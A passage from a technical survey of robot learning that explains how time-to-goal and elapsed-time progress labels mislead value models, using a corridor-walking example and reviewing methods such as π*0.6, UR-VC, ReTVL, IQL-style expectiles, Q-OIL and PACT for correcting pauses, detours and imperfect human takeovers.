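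Zhong and Lee (2026), in *Progress Predicts Policy*, use both labels, slightly rescaled. Elapsed share has the same starting and ending values in every recording, while steps remaining preserves differences in length. They use steps remaining for a task in which a robot flips a doll that starts in a random pose and turns it the right way round. If the doll starts face up, the recording begins with a pose that another recording reaches only after the flip. Elapsed share would label that pose 0 in the first recording and perhaps 0.5 in the second, although the same work remains in both.

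### A pause counts as progress

Over $H$ steps, the elapsed share changes by

$$\frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T}$$

The result does not depend on $t$. Steps that advance the task, change nothing or undo earlier work therefore all get the same score within a recording, as Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *UR-VC*.

If the walker pauses for ten steps at position 5, the walk takes 20 steps. The walker arrives at position 5 with a label of 0.25 and leaves with 0.75, so half of the recorded progress happens while the walker stands still. Each step forward raises the label by 0.05 instead of 0.1. A program that kept only the steps with the largest gains from both recordings would keep the whole quick walk and discard the whole interrupted one, including ten forward steps that were just as good as those in the quick walk.

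A detour has the same effect. If a walker goes back from position 5 to position 3 and then continues to the door, the walk takes 14 steps. The label rises by 0.07 with each step in the wrong direction, and position 4 receives three different labels: 0.29, 0.43 and 0.57. *SARM* (2025) raises a related objection for folding T-shirts, where the duration and order of movements vary greatly.

A model that learns from many recordings smooths out some of this. Suppose it takes only the walker's position as input and trains on the quick walk and the interrupted one. It predicts 0.3 at position 4, 0.5 at position 5 and 0.7 at position 6. Waiting at position 5 now correctly gains nothing. But the steps into and out of position 5 gain 0.2 each, while every other step gains 0.075, because the model attributes the time spent on the phone to the movements just before and after the call.

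The steps-remaining label has the same flaw, even before any model smooths it. It rises by one at every step, whatever the person does, and each step subtracts one point, so every action scores zero. Either label can distinguish good actions from bad only when a model compares recordings.

A model that reproduces the labels almost perfectly may still choose actions poorly. Using simulated robot tasks, Zhong and Lee trained a model only to predict how much of each demonstration's time had elapsed, and it ranked the moments of each demonstration in nearly the right order (an average correlation of 0.99). But when they had the robot move in whatever direction the model predicted would raise progress fastest, it succeeded in one of 2,000 attempts. Part of the failure came from a component they had held fixed during training, since a version that also learned from the operators' actions, with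 that component still fixed, succeeded only 5% of the time.

### The labels behind π\*0.6

The number of steps remaining is central to a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). The model turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then practices particular tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

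A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that mark alone:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The return from any moment of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left, and failed attempts get much lower returns. Amin and colleagues divide these returns by the length of the task's longest recorded attempt, so values lie between −1 and 0. All recordings of a task share the same divisor, so a slow attempt still starts with a lower value than a quick one, whereas with elapsed share both would start at the same value.

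A separate network, the value model, learns to predict the return from the current observation and the instruction. It predicts a probability for each of 201 bins across the range of values and takes the probability-weighted average as the value.

One long interruption can make these predictions coarser for everyone. Suppose one walker takes a five-minute phone call, making the longest corridor walk 310 steps. If the 201 bins are evenly spaced, each covers about a step and a half, and an ordinary ten-step walk spans seven of them.

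The next stage uses the value model to estimate the advantage of each recorded action:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. An action scores well if, $N$ steps later, the task is further along than the value model predicted. During practice, $N$ is 50, which is one second at the robot's 50 commands per second. During pretraining, $N$ extends to the end of the recording, which requires only one prediction from the value model.

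An action counts as positive if its advantage is above a threshold. Amin and colleagues set the threshold separately for each task, so that about 30% of the demonstration data is positive in pretraining and about 40% of the robot's attempts are positive later. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to 10%, because training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot. The policy trains on both positive and negative actions, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When controlling the robot, the policy receives the positive label.

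When the policy first trains on demonstrations of a particular task, every action counts as positive, whether or not it meets the threshold. The same is true of every correction, in which an operator takes over from the robot during an attempt. Amin and colleagues consider this treatment of corrections reasonable if experts always make good ones, but they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

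Other groups have adopted the method with small changes. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a robot model for desktop tasks, also subtracts one point per step, uses 201 bins and marks all human-controlled actions as positive. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses the method as a baseline with a lookahead of 30 frames.

Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations, practice with this method more than doubled the number of successful espresso drinks and varied laundry items per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But the gain came from several sources, including the robot's own attempts and, for some tasks, human corrections, so a robot can improve a great deal while its value model still misjudges places where people happened to stop.

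### A bypass around the pause

Amin and colleagues state that their value model estimates the value of the behavior in the data, which is $V^\pi$ and not $V^*$. During pretraining the estimate reflects the human demonstrators, and during practice it reflects a mixture of humans and earlier versions of the robot.

Suppose half of all walkers pause at position 5 for ten time steps to answer a phone. From position 4, the direct route to the door takes six steps without the pause and 16 with it, an average of 11. A side passage leads from position 4 to position 6 in four steps, which makes that route eight steps long, so the learned values favor it. A robot wouldn't stop to answer a phone, so taking the side passage would add two steps to every trip.

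The error comes from using $V^\pi$, the value of the person's actual behavior, where $V^*$, the value of optimal behavior, is needed. The reward function itself is reasonable, because a penalty of one point per step fairly describes someone who wants to arrive soon.

Rarer pauses can also make the bypass look better. If a share $q$ of walkers pause for $k$ steps, the direct way averages $6 + qk$ steps, and the bypass looks better whenever $qk$ exceeds 2. This happens if more than one walker in five pauses for ten steps, or if more than one in 150 takes a five-minute call. Interruptions that are equally likely at every step do less harm because they lengthen both routes in proportion, so the direct one still looks better.

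The spread of the value model's predictions across its 201 bins hints at the mistake. At position 4, the predictions for the direct way should have one peak at six steps and another at 16. Their average is 11 steps, which no walker took. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object similarly to averaging when a progress model cannot tell which of two stages a robot has reached. A program that used only the six-step peak would choose the direct way. But the predictions would have the same two peaks if the door at position 5 jammed half the time, and then the robot would be right to go round.

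How much this affects the policy depends on the lookahead. Suppose 100 walkers reach position 4. Ten take the bypass, 45 go straight without pausing, and 45 go straight but pause. On average, the 100 walkers need 10.7 more steps to reach the goal. At position 5, the value model predicts 9.6 remaining steps because it averages over all frames there, including those recorded late in a pause.

| Choice at position 4 | Walkers | Advantage, looking ahead to the end | Advantage, looking one step ahead |
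|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no pause | 45 | +4.7 | +0.1 |
| Direct, with a pause | 45 | −5.3 | +0.1 |
| Bypass | 10 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

With a threshold of 1, the long lookahead marks 55 choices as positive, ten of them bypasses. A policy that reproduces the positive choices takes the bypass 18% of the time, up from 10%. A threshold of 3 would exclude the bypass. The one-step lookahead ends too early to show who pauses, so with a threshold of 1 only the bypass counts as positive, and the policy always takes it. The one-second lookahead that Amin and colleagues use during practice would have the same problem with a pause of several seconds.

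The long lookahead also has a weakness, because it marks the same step at position 2 as good if the walker's phone later stays silent and as bad if it rings. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is noisier, but found that it works well with large amounts of varied data. That makes sense for phone calls, which are unrelated to the earlier step and so do not favor one choice over another on average.

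Practice can correct the values, but only if the robot tries the direct route. Suppose the data begin with 100 direct walks, half of them with a ten-step pause. The robot would have to add more than 150 direct walks without a pause to bring the average below eight steps. A robot that has learned to take the bypass will rarely try the direct route. Amin and colleagues describe their robot's exploration as largely greedy, with new behavior coming mainly from randomness in the policy and from people who intervene.

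### Waiting itself still scores badly

The robot doesn't learn to wait if the value model estimates the value of position 5 from the current observation alone. A step of waiting then has a reward of −1 and leaves the value unchanged, so its advantage is −1. Leaving has an advantage of $-1 - 4 + 9.6 = 4.6$. A policy trained to produce actions with positive advantage will therefore walk straight on if it reaches position 5. A good value model correctly penalizes waiting, but it also mistakenly penalizes being at position 5.

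This protection disappears if the value model has memorized individual recordings. It then predicts 15 remaining steps when the pause in a particular walk begins and 14 a step later, so waiting has an advantage of $-1 - 14 + 15 = 0$, the same as every other action.

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) studied a robot arm that moves a chess king between named squares. Their large value model memorized its training episodes after several passes through the data, and its labels became uninformative. They switched to a smaller model and trained it for one pass. The resulting policy responded to the labels in simulation, succeeding in 30% of trials with the positive label and 24% with the negative one. But it did not outperform behavior cloning by more than the noise of the test. Kripner and Straka left out the pretraining with advantage labels and the human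 corrections, so they did not test the full method. Their result shows only that the labels alone don't guarantee a gain.

The rule that all corrections are positive also removes the protection against copying hesitation. An operator who takes over a robot may need a moment to see what went wrong. The value model would give each step of that hesitation a negative advantage, but the rule labels it positive. Every pause in the demonstrations that begin the training for a particular task is also labeled positive. In both cases the robot learns to pause as the person did when it is given the positive label, which is the label it will receive in operation.

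Some pauses should get a positive label because they prevent mistakes. Suppose a ten-step pause before a delicate grasp lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 5%. The pause loses ten points but reduces the expected failure penalty by 5% of the full penalty, $C_{\text{fail}}$, so it is worthwhile only if $C_{\text{fail}}$ is above 200. *Meituan-Robotics-0* sets this penalty to a maximum length, $T_{\max}$. If $T_{\max}$ were 100 steps, the pause would look like a waste of time. If the data contained only successful recordings, the value model would learn that the pause takes time but not that it prevents failures.

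### How often demonstrators stand still

Time-to-goal labels do little harm if people work at a steady pace. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) measured how closely progress tracks elapsed time in recordings of repetitive tasks. Its predictor receives only the number of elapsed steps and estimates how many repetitions are complete by taking the most common count at that step in other demonstrations.

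| Demonstrations | Accuracy from elapsed time alone | Accuracy of always guessing the most common count |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot picks up a cube one to five times | 89% | 47% |
| Simulated robot swings a cube back and forth one to three times | 80% | 42% |
| Person operates a real robot, dishes task, three repetitions | 93% | 37% |
| Person operates a real robot, three tasks, irregular recordings included | 62% | 39% |

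Elapsed time measures progress well in the steady recordings, but it becomes much less reliable when the data include repeated grasps and varying numbers of objects.

Long periods of stillness were rare. Zhang and An looked for stretches of at least two seconds in which the robot's hand moved less than half a millimeter per frame. They found them in none of the demonstrations in one data set, 1.8% of those in another and 1.1% of those in a third. If 1.8% of corridor walkers paused at position 5, the pause would have to last more than 111 steps to make the bypass look better.

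But these counts describe the data that programs train on, and the original recordings may have contained many more pauses. Zhang and An warn that someone may have trimmed idle frames before publication. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents another robot model, reports thorough trimming of this kind. From a large public collection of robot recordings, it kept only stretches of continuous movement lasting at least a second, and it describes the remaining 74,604 episodes as free of significant pauses. The two-second test also misses slow approaches, trembling and failed attempts, because the hand keeps moving.

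Wang and colleagues counted errors such as empty grasps and dropped objects. They marked 18 in 1,953 demonstrations of parcel handling, but 400 in 1,203 recordings of a robot scanning and storing medicine bottles. The difference is partly because about a fifth of the bottle recordings show the robot working on its own until a person steps in. The average error in the bottle data lasted just under two seconds. Every recording ended in success, so labels based on the share of time elapsed would have counted all of those seconds as progress.

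Steady demonstrations can also teach a robot to rely on elapsed time. Zhang and An tested a policy that must remember how many repetitions it has made and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 frames, evenly spaced over the attempt and stamped with the time. When the researchers made the robot stop twice for five seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 attempts at picking up a cube and from 44 to 10 of 50 at swinging it. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early.

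When the robot paused but its memory left out the frames from the pause, successes returned to 45 and 47. The researchers also changed the time stamps without pausing the robot. With the clock running one and a half times as fast, the robot picked up the cube only 18 times, and every failure was an early press. At half speed, it succeeded 24 times and usually failed by making extra repetitions. The policy had evidently learned to use elapsed time to measure progress.

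This policy learned by copying actions, without time-to-goal labels. Training on such labels encourages a model even more to rely on the clock, because it has to predict time. The value model in π\*0.6 is less exposed to this problem, since it predicts from the current observation and receives no time stamp. But a model can use other cues in place of a clock. Zhong and Lee warn that theirs may judge progress from the arm's movement instead of changes in the objects. Zhang and An's pauses were scripted and simulated, and other policies varied widely in their response. One of two independently developed policies still picked up the cube correctly in 47 of 50 attempts when it paused, while the other did so in 7 of 50.

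Adding artificial pauses to the training data did not solve the problem. On the cube task, pauses no longer lowered success, but only because the retrained policy had become worse at counting when there were no pauses.

Teaching a robot to ignore all pauses would also be wrong, because waiting is sometimes part of the task. In another of the simulated tasks, the robot has to press a button at the right moment, and in 98 of 100 demonstrations it first hovers motionless above the button, typically for 198 steps. A value model given information about only the robot and the button would score every step of that wait as a loss.

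## Methods that correct time-to-goal labels

A time-to-goal label depends on both how far a task has progressed and how long one person took to finish it. To separate the two, researchers compare recordings with each other, ask people to mark mistakes, or estimate how quickly the task could have been finished from each moment instead of how quickly it was.

### Averaging labels across recordings

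Zhao and colleagues treat the elapsed share as a faulty measurement of progress. If a state's true progress is $p$, its label in recording $e$ is

$$g^{(e)} = p + \varepsilon_e$$

where $\varepsilon_e$ is a timing error peculiar to that recording. If these errors are independent and average zero, the mean label over many recordings approaches $p$.

Their method, UR-VC, applies this idea to every frame $i$. It searches each of the other recordings for frames whose labels lie within 0.3 of $g_i$, and keeps the one that looks most like frame $i$ to a pretrained image model. It discards that match if the similarity is below 0.90, where identical images score 1. If $n$ recordings still have a match, and $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are the labels of those matches, the corrected label is their average:

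$$\hat g_i = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}$$

Each recording contributes only one frame, because a long pause would otherwise contribute hundreds of near-identical frames with related errors.

Suppose nine people walk the corridor in ten steps, and a tenth person stops at position 5 for ten steps to take a phone call. Before correction, the tenth person's label rises from 0.25 to 0.75 during the call. The other nine walks all label position 5 as 0.5, so the corrected label is 0.5 for every frame of the call, and waiting no longer counts as progress. The label for position 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the label for position 6 falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so each step forward again adds 0.1.

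Because the search is limited to 0.3, the method cannot change a label by more than that. If the call lasts 30 steps, the labels at position 5 run from 0.125 to 0.875. The method corrects those between 0.2 and 0.8, but it finds no match for the first three and last three frames of the call, which keep their old labels. As a result, the label jumps from 0.175 to 0.5 while the walker stands still.

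A wider limit would cause other errors, because frames that look alike can belong to different stages of a task. On the eight-step round trip between desk and printer, position 2 is labeled 0.25 on the way out and 0.75 on the way back, and the limit keeps these two labels separate. It does not separate the two labels for position 3, which are only 0.25 apart.

Averaging cannot remove a pause that many people share. If all ten walkers stop at position 5 for ten steps, every recording gives position 4 a label of 0.2 and position 6 a label of 0.8. Averaging leaves these labels unchanged, so two steps out of ten still account for 60% of the progress. In the formula, the error now includes a part $b$ common to all recordings, so the mean approaches $p + b$ instead of $p$ as recordings are added. Shared errors are likely in robot data, since operators tend to hesitate in the same places, such as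 just before a grasp.

One correction is to measure distance instead of time. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) adds up how far the robot's hand moves and turns and how much its gripper opens or closes. A pause adds nothing to this total, even if every demonstrator pauses. But detours and trembling add to it just as useful movement does. The paper uses the measure to change the pace of recordings, where counting wasted movement matters less than it would for scoring progress.

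Zhao and colleagues tested UR-VC on 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding garments. For 98% of frames, at least one other recording contained a sufficiently similar frame. Uncorrected labels can never fall, but for 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 1.7 seconds or so. In one illustrated case, a grasp slips and wrinkles return to a garment the robot had already smoothed. The researchers had no independent measure of progress, so they could not tell how many of the other drops were real setbacks and how many came from poor matches.

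They then marked the 20% of frames with the largest corrected gains as positive and trained a policy with these labels. This policy succeeded in 142 of 180 attempts, against 131 of 180 for a baseline policy. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five. Eight of the eleven extra successes came on a tablecloth, one of six table surfaces in the test.

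Even a clear gain would not have shown that the correction works, because the baseline had no advantage labels. The gain could have come from using advantage labels of any kind, even rough ones. A policy trained with uncorrected time labels would have been a more informative comparison.

### Marking where a correction starts

People can also point out mistakes directly. In ReTVL, a method proposed by Qin and colleagues, an annotator marks when an operator starts to correct a mistake, for example by reopening a gripper that closed beside a block. The annotator does not mark when the mistake began or when the recovery ended, because people agree less about those moments. Three annotators' marks differed by an average of 0.19 seconds for the start of the correction, 0.51 seconds for the start of the mistake and 0.66 seconds for the end of the recovery.

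Away from the marks, the value model learns from ordinary $t/T$ labels. Within 2.4 seconds of a mark it learns from comparisons instead, on the assumption that value drops before the correction starts and rebounds afterwards. The program samples pairs of short stretches of video, $h^+$ and $h^-$, where $h^-$ is closer to the mark and should have the lower value. It then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-d/6}\, \ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+) - V(h^-)}{0.1}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

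where $d$ is the distance from $h^+$ to the mark, in frames of a fifth of a second. Apart from the weight $e^{-d/6}$, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 10$, and the annotator's mark takes the place of a judge's answer.

In a one-minute recording, a model whose ratings rise steadily with elapsed time rates the moment two seconds before a mark 0.033 lower than the mark. That pair has a loss of 0.87 before weighting. If the model instead rated the earlier moment 0.3 higher than the mark, the loss would fall to 0.05.

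The value model was trained on 30 recordings for each of four tasks with a real robot arm, then tested on 20 new recordings per task. At 74% of the marked corrections, its average value over the preceding second was higher than its value at the mark. The figure was 30% for a value model in the style of π\*0.6, trained on the number of steps to success. Both models usually showed the rebound (97% and 85%), but this is easy to achieve because any model whose values rise with elapsed time shows it too.

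This test favors ReTVL because it checks for the shape that ReTVL's loss trains the model to produce. The training weights are more useful evidence. Qin and colleagues trained a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that raised the predicted value. Ordinary copying gives every action a weight of 1. Actions that annotators had separately labeled as bad received an average weight of 0.11 with ReTVL and 0.54 with the π\*0.6-style model.

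| Successes in 20 trials | ReTVL | π\*0.6-style value model | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Stack blocks | 19 | 16 | 9 |
| Fold a towel | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Open a drawer and put an object inside | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 80% | 63% | 41% |

ReTVL beat the π\*0.6-style model on all four tasks, though by only three or four successes on each. Over all 80 trials, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 70. The comparison tests only the value model, since neither policy was trained through practice on the robot, as π\*0.6 is.

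Part of the benefit comes from using comparisons. When the researchers instead added artificial drops to the time labels around each mark, the model gave the moments before a mistake a higher value at only 49% of the marks. Marking a recording takes about 43 seconds of work.

ReTVL does not handle plain pauses. A pause for a phone call involves no correction, so its frames keep their $t/T$ labels and still count as progress. Marking the call as a mistake would also be wrong, because the model would learn that standing at position 5 is a setback. *HELP* (2026) requires more from annotators, who give selected moments a positive or negative progress value and also mark where the task stagnates. The stagnation marks could handle the phone call, but the annotator has to judge whether a motionless robot is wasting time or waiting for a reason.

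### Using the best continuation instead of the average

In the bypass example, half of all walkers pause at position 5, so the direct route from position 4 takes 11 steps on average and the side passage takes eight. A robot that never answers the phone needs only six steps for the direct route. Dynamic programming can find this out by building the value of each state from the best recorded step out of it:

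$$V(s) = \max_{s \to s'} \bigl[-1 + V(s')\bigr]$$

The calculation starts at the door, with a value of 0, and works backward to position 6, with a value of −4. The records contain two kinds of step from position 5. Walking on is worth $-1 - 4 = -5$. Staying is worth $-1 + V(5)$, which is always lower than $V(5)$ and so can never be the maximum, which makes position 5 worth −5. From position 4, the direct route is worth −6 and the side passage −8, so the robot goes straight on.

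This works even if every walker pauses, because the program can join the steps before the pause to the steps after it. This joining, which researchers call stitching, requires position 5 to look the same throughout the pause. If everyone takes a call there and the recordings show the phone, each moment of the call may count as a separate state. Every recorded path through position 5 then includes the whole call, and the side passage looks better again.

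Stitching can also cut out waits that matter. In Zhang and An's button task, where the robot has to wait for the right moment to press, dynamic programming treats the entire wait as unnecessary if its frames look alike.

Real camera images never repeat exactly, so a neural network has to estimate the values. Each estimate depends on others, so an overestimate at position 6 spreads to positions 5 and 4, and taking the maximum favors overestimates. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods trained directly on recorded times often perform better in practice, although they estimate how long the demonstrators took rather than the shortest possible time.

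Their own method starts from the demonstrators' times and adds constraints that pull the estimates toward the shortest ones. One is the triangle inequality, $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$: getting from $s$ to a goal $g$ can't take longer than going by way of $w$. Another says that choosing an action takes no time, so $d(s,(s,a)) = 0$. Putting the chosen action in place of $w$ gives

$$d(s,g) \le d\bigl((s,a),g\bigr) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

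The estimated time from position 5 therefore can't exceed the time after stepping forward, no matter how often people stood still there. A third constraint averages over the chance outcomes of an action. Myers and colleagues prove that the method finds the shortest distances if the demonstrators take every action in every state at least sometimes, a condition that human demonstrations of a robot task will not meet.

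*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) also combines recorded times with estimates built from other estimates. It uses the latter for longer distances and for pairs of moments from different recordings. It penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, which moves the result toward the quickest times the data support.

### How luck misleads an optimistic estimate

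A maximum can depend on one fluke. An expectile is a less extreme choice, somewhere between the average and the maximum. Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, define the expectile $u$ of an uncertain quantity $X$ by

$$(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(u - X, 0)\bigr] = \tau\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(X - u, 0)\bigr]$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, $u$ is the average. As $\tau$ approaches 1, disappointing outcomes count for less and $u$ approaches the maximum.

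For every two walkers in the bypass example, the records contain ten stays and two forward steps at position 5. If $V$ is the value of position 5, each stay suggests a value of $V - 1$ and each forward step suggests −5. The balance is $(1-\tau) \cdot 10 = \tau \cdot 2\,(-5 - V)$, which gives

$$V = -5 - \frac{5(1-\tau)}{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the value is −10, which corresponds to the misleading average of 11 steps from position 4. At $\tau = 0.9$ it is −5.6, so the direct route appears to take 6.6 steps. Any $\tau$ above 5/7 makes the direct route appear shorter than the side passage.

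But suppose people stop at position 5 for ten steps because a door there jams half the time. The recorded positions are the same as before, so the estimate is still 6.6 steps. This is too low because it treats the walkers' luck in finding the door working as something the robot can choose. If the robot went straight on, it would need 11 steps on average, three more than through the side passage.

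The recorded actions can distinguish the two cases. A walker on the phone doesn't try to move, whereas one at a jammed door pushes but can't get through. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses this difference. It first estimates the value of each action by averaging over what followed it, then applies the expectile only to the choice among recorded actions.

| Estimated steps from position 4 by the direct route | Phone call | Jammed door |
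|---|---|---|
| Steps a robot would really need, on average | 6 | 11 |
| Average over all walkers | 11 | 11 |
| Expectile over everything that followed, $\tau = 0.9$ | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Expectile over actions only, $\tau = 0.9$ | 6.6 | 11 |

The side passage takes eight steps, so only the last method picks the right route in both cases. Panahi and colleagues use an expectile that includes chance outcomes. Their proof that it leads to the best policy covers only worlds where each action has only one possible result.

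*ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, accepts the risk from luck in return for more data. Its value model learns partly from videos of people doing the same tasks with their own hands, which contain no robot actions for IQL to evaluate. It therefore applies the expectile to everything that followed, using a target that looks $H = 16$ steps ahead:

$$\hat V_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1} r_i + V(s_{t+H})$$

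Training weights an error by $\tau$ if the target is above the current estimate and by $1-\tau$ if it is below. The researchers use this optimistic estimate because much of their data comes from people who were struggling to rescue a robot.

### How good human takeovers are

In many training setups, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. Developers often treat these corrections as expert behavior. Like π\*0.6 and *Meituan-Robotics-0*, the version of the method tested in *Learning from Fleet Experience* labels every correction as positive, even when its estimated advantage is below the threshold.

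The operators in *ROVE* control a humanoid robot with a headset and a motion-capture system. When they take over, their own posture doesn't quite match the robot's, and they can't feel what its hands are touching. Even skilled operators first hesitate, pull a hand back or adjust to the robot's position. A policy that copied the takeovers did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations, both at erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, and it often hesitated too.

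*ROVE* therefore separates this period of adjustment from the recovery that follows. The program subtracts one point for each step and 500 points when the adjustment ends. The 500-point penalty lowers the value of the robot's failing approach and the operator's fumbling, but not of the recovery. Over three rounds of data collection and training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task (30 trials).

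Placing the penalty too early could be harmful, because an optimistic estimate might then assign a high value to fumbling that merely happened to precede a quick recovery. The experiment supports this only weakly. With the penalty at the start of the takeover, the success rate at the whiteboard was 50%, compared with 80% for the standard version, but that run also used a lookahead of 50 steps instead of 16. The fair comparison is with a run that used the 50-step lookahead and kept the later penalty, which succeeded 65% of the time, a difference of three successes in 20 trials.

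Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured the quality of takeovers directly. Eight people who were familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The researchers had separately trained a near-optimal policy and its action values $Q^*$, from which they estimated $n(s,a)$, the number of steps to the goal after action $a$ if everything afterwards goes perfectly. They scored each action by its relative time-to-goal:

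$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action of the reference policy, which scores 1.00 by definition. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16, and every participant's takeovers scored worse than their demonstrations.

The order of these averages is more credible than their size. At position 5 of the corridor, standing still for a step scores only $6/5 = 1.2$, and even stepping backward scores 1.4. An average of 3.16 would require many actions that undid a lot of progress or happened very close to the goal. The average may also be this high because the learned values were wrong for actions that the reference policy rarely took.

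Another of the study's measures is the reduction in estimated distance to the goal over a whole takeover, divided by the number of steps taken. Because it covers the whole takeover, it depends less on single actions. By this measure, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% left the robot farther from the goal than when the person stepped in.

The person's action was still better than the robot's in most corrections, from 52% to 70% depending on the participant. This supports using takeovers as hints about where to explore, but not labeling every one as good.

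Teegavarapu and colleagues do this by adding a small bonus $b$ to each step under human control. The bonus creates a new problem, because a robot that receives it whenever someone steps in could learn to get stuck. They prevent this with two sets of action values. $Q_{\text{TD}}$ learns from the task reward alone, while $Q_{\text{Opt}}$, which guides the robot, learns from the target

$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{TD}}(s', a')$$

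The last term contains no bonus, so the bonus applies only to the step that received it and doesn't spread back to the failure that led to the takeover. In a small grid example with only one set of values, the bonus spread to every state the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. The bonus also matters less as the robot improves, because people step in less often.

A two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts with the bonus, and never without it. In a coffee-pouring task, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the bonus and three of ten without. Setting $b$ to zero turns one method into the other, so these tests isolate the bonus much better than the garment-folding test isolates UR-VC's correction. They do not show that the method works equally well with different supervisors.

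### Blame for the steps before a takeover

A takeover is also evidence about what the robot did just before it. Suppose a robot turns back at position 5, wanders to position 3, and reaches the door only because a person takes over. The attempt ends in success, so ordinary reinforcement learning passes the reward back through every step, and the steps in the wrong direction get almost as much credit as the others.

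In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this credit with a method called PACT. They first train a progress model on 20 demonstrations with $t/T$ labels. PACT then searches each rescued attempt for the last point before the takeover where predicted progress begins to fall by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect segment runs from that point, at time $t_a$, until progress rises three times in a row or the person takes over, at time $t_r$.

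The program then compares the person's first action with the one the robot would have taken in the same state $s_h$. If the current action values favor the robot's action, it lowers the training target $y_t$ for each step of the suspect segment:

$$\hat y_t = y_t - e^{-3(t_r - t)/(t_r - t_a)}\, \max\bigl(Q(s_h, a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s_h, a_{\text{human}}),\, 0\bigr)$$

The first step of the segment loses 5% of the difference and the last step loses all of it, because later steps are more likely to have caused the takeover. The method also directly trains the policy to move toward the person's action and away from the robot's.

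On five tasks with a real robot arm, the method's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for a standard method for learning from takeovers. Humans controlled 32.3% of steps, compared with 47.1% under the standard method. In a test on one task, inserting a block into a slot, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the correction to the targets, so the correction seems to contribute much of the gain.

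The corrected values are not clearly more accurate. On the suspect segments, the standard method overestimated the observed return by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks. But the observed return includes the effect of the person's rescue, so a lower value may be closer to what the robot would have achieved alone.

PACT assumes that the person's action is better than the robot's. In the simulated takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues analyzed, this assumption was wrong 30% to 48% of the time. The formula makes a correction only when the learned values contradict this assumption, and in some of those cases the values will have been right.

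PACT's search for the suspect segment can also miss a robot that stands completely still before a takeover, because its predicted progress may not drop. Such stalls matter because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while, rather than in response to one bad action. Liu and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations used to train the progress model advance smoothly, and they acknowledge that repetitive or uneven ones may make its predictions less accurate.

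*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by having the operator step in earlier. A headset shows the operator the robot's planned movement in the real workspace, and the operator can take over before the robot carries it out. The program then pairs the abandoned plan with what the operator did from the same position over the same length of time. It doesn't have to work out which earlier steps caused a mistake, but if the operator hesitates after taking over, the hesitation becomes part of the preferred example.

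## Filtering, weighting and ranking imperfect demonstrations

Researchers can change which recorded actions a program learns from and how much each one counts, instead of correcting labels. They can delete pauses, give careless demonstrators less weight, or rank whole demonstrations and infer a reward function from the ranking. Each method needs a way to tell flawed behavior from good behavior, and slowness is an unreliable sign of flawed behavior.

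### How a copied pause becomes permanent

Behavior cloning, which copies recorded actions, can turn a short human pause into an endless one. In the corridor walk with an eight-second stop, a program that receives only the position learns to wait at position 5 with probability 8/9. It never leaves if it always picks the most probable action, but if it picks actions at random with the learned probabilities, it waits eight seconds on average, as the person did.

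Robot logs make this worse because they record actions many times a second. At 50 readings a second, a one-second pause adds 50 waiting actions, while each demonstrator leaves the spot only once. Waiting becomes the most common action there if more than one demonstrator in 50 pauses for a second. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which trained a policy to play the video game Minecraft from recordings of people, reports that the people did nothing in 35% of recorded steps, but policies cloned from such data were often idle more than 95% of the time.

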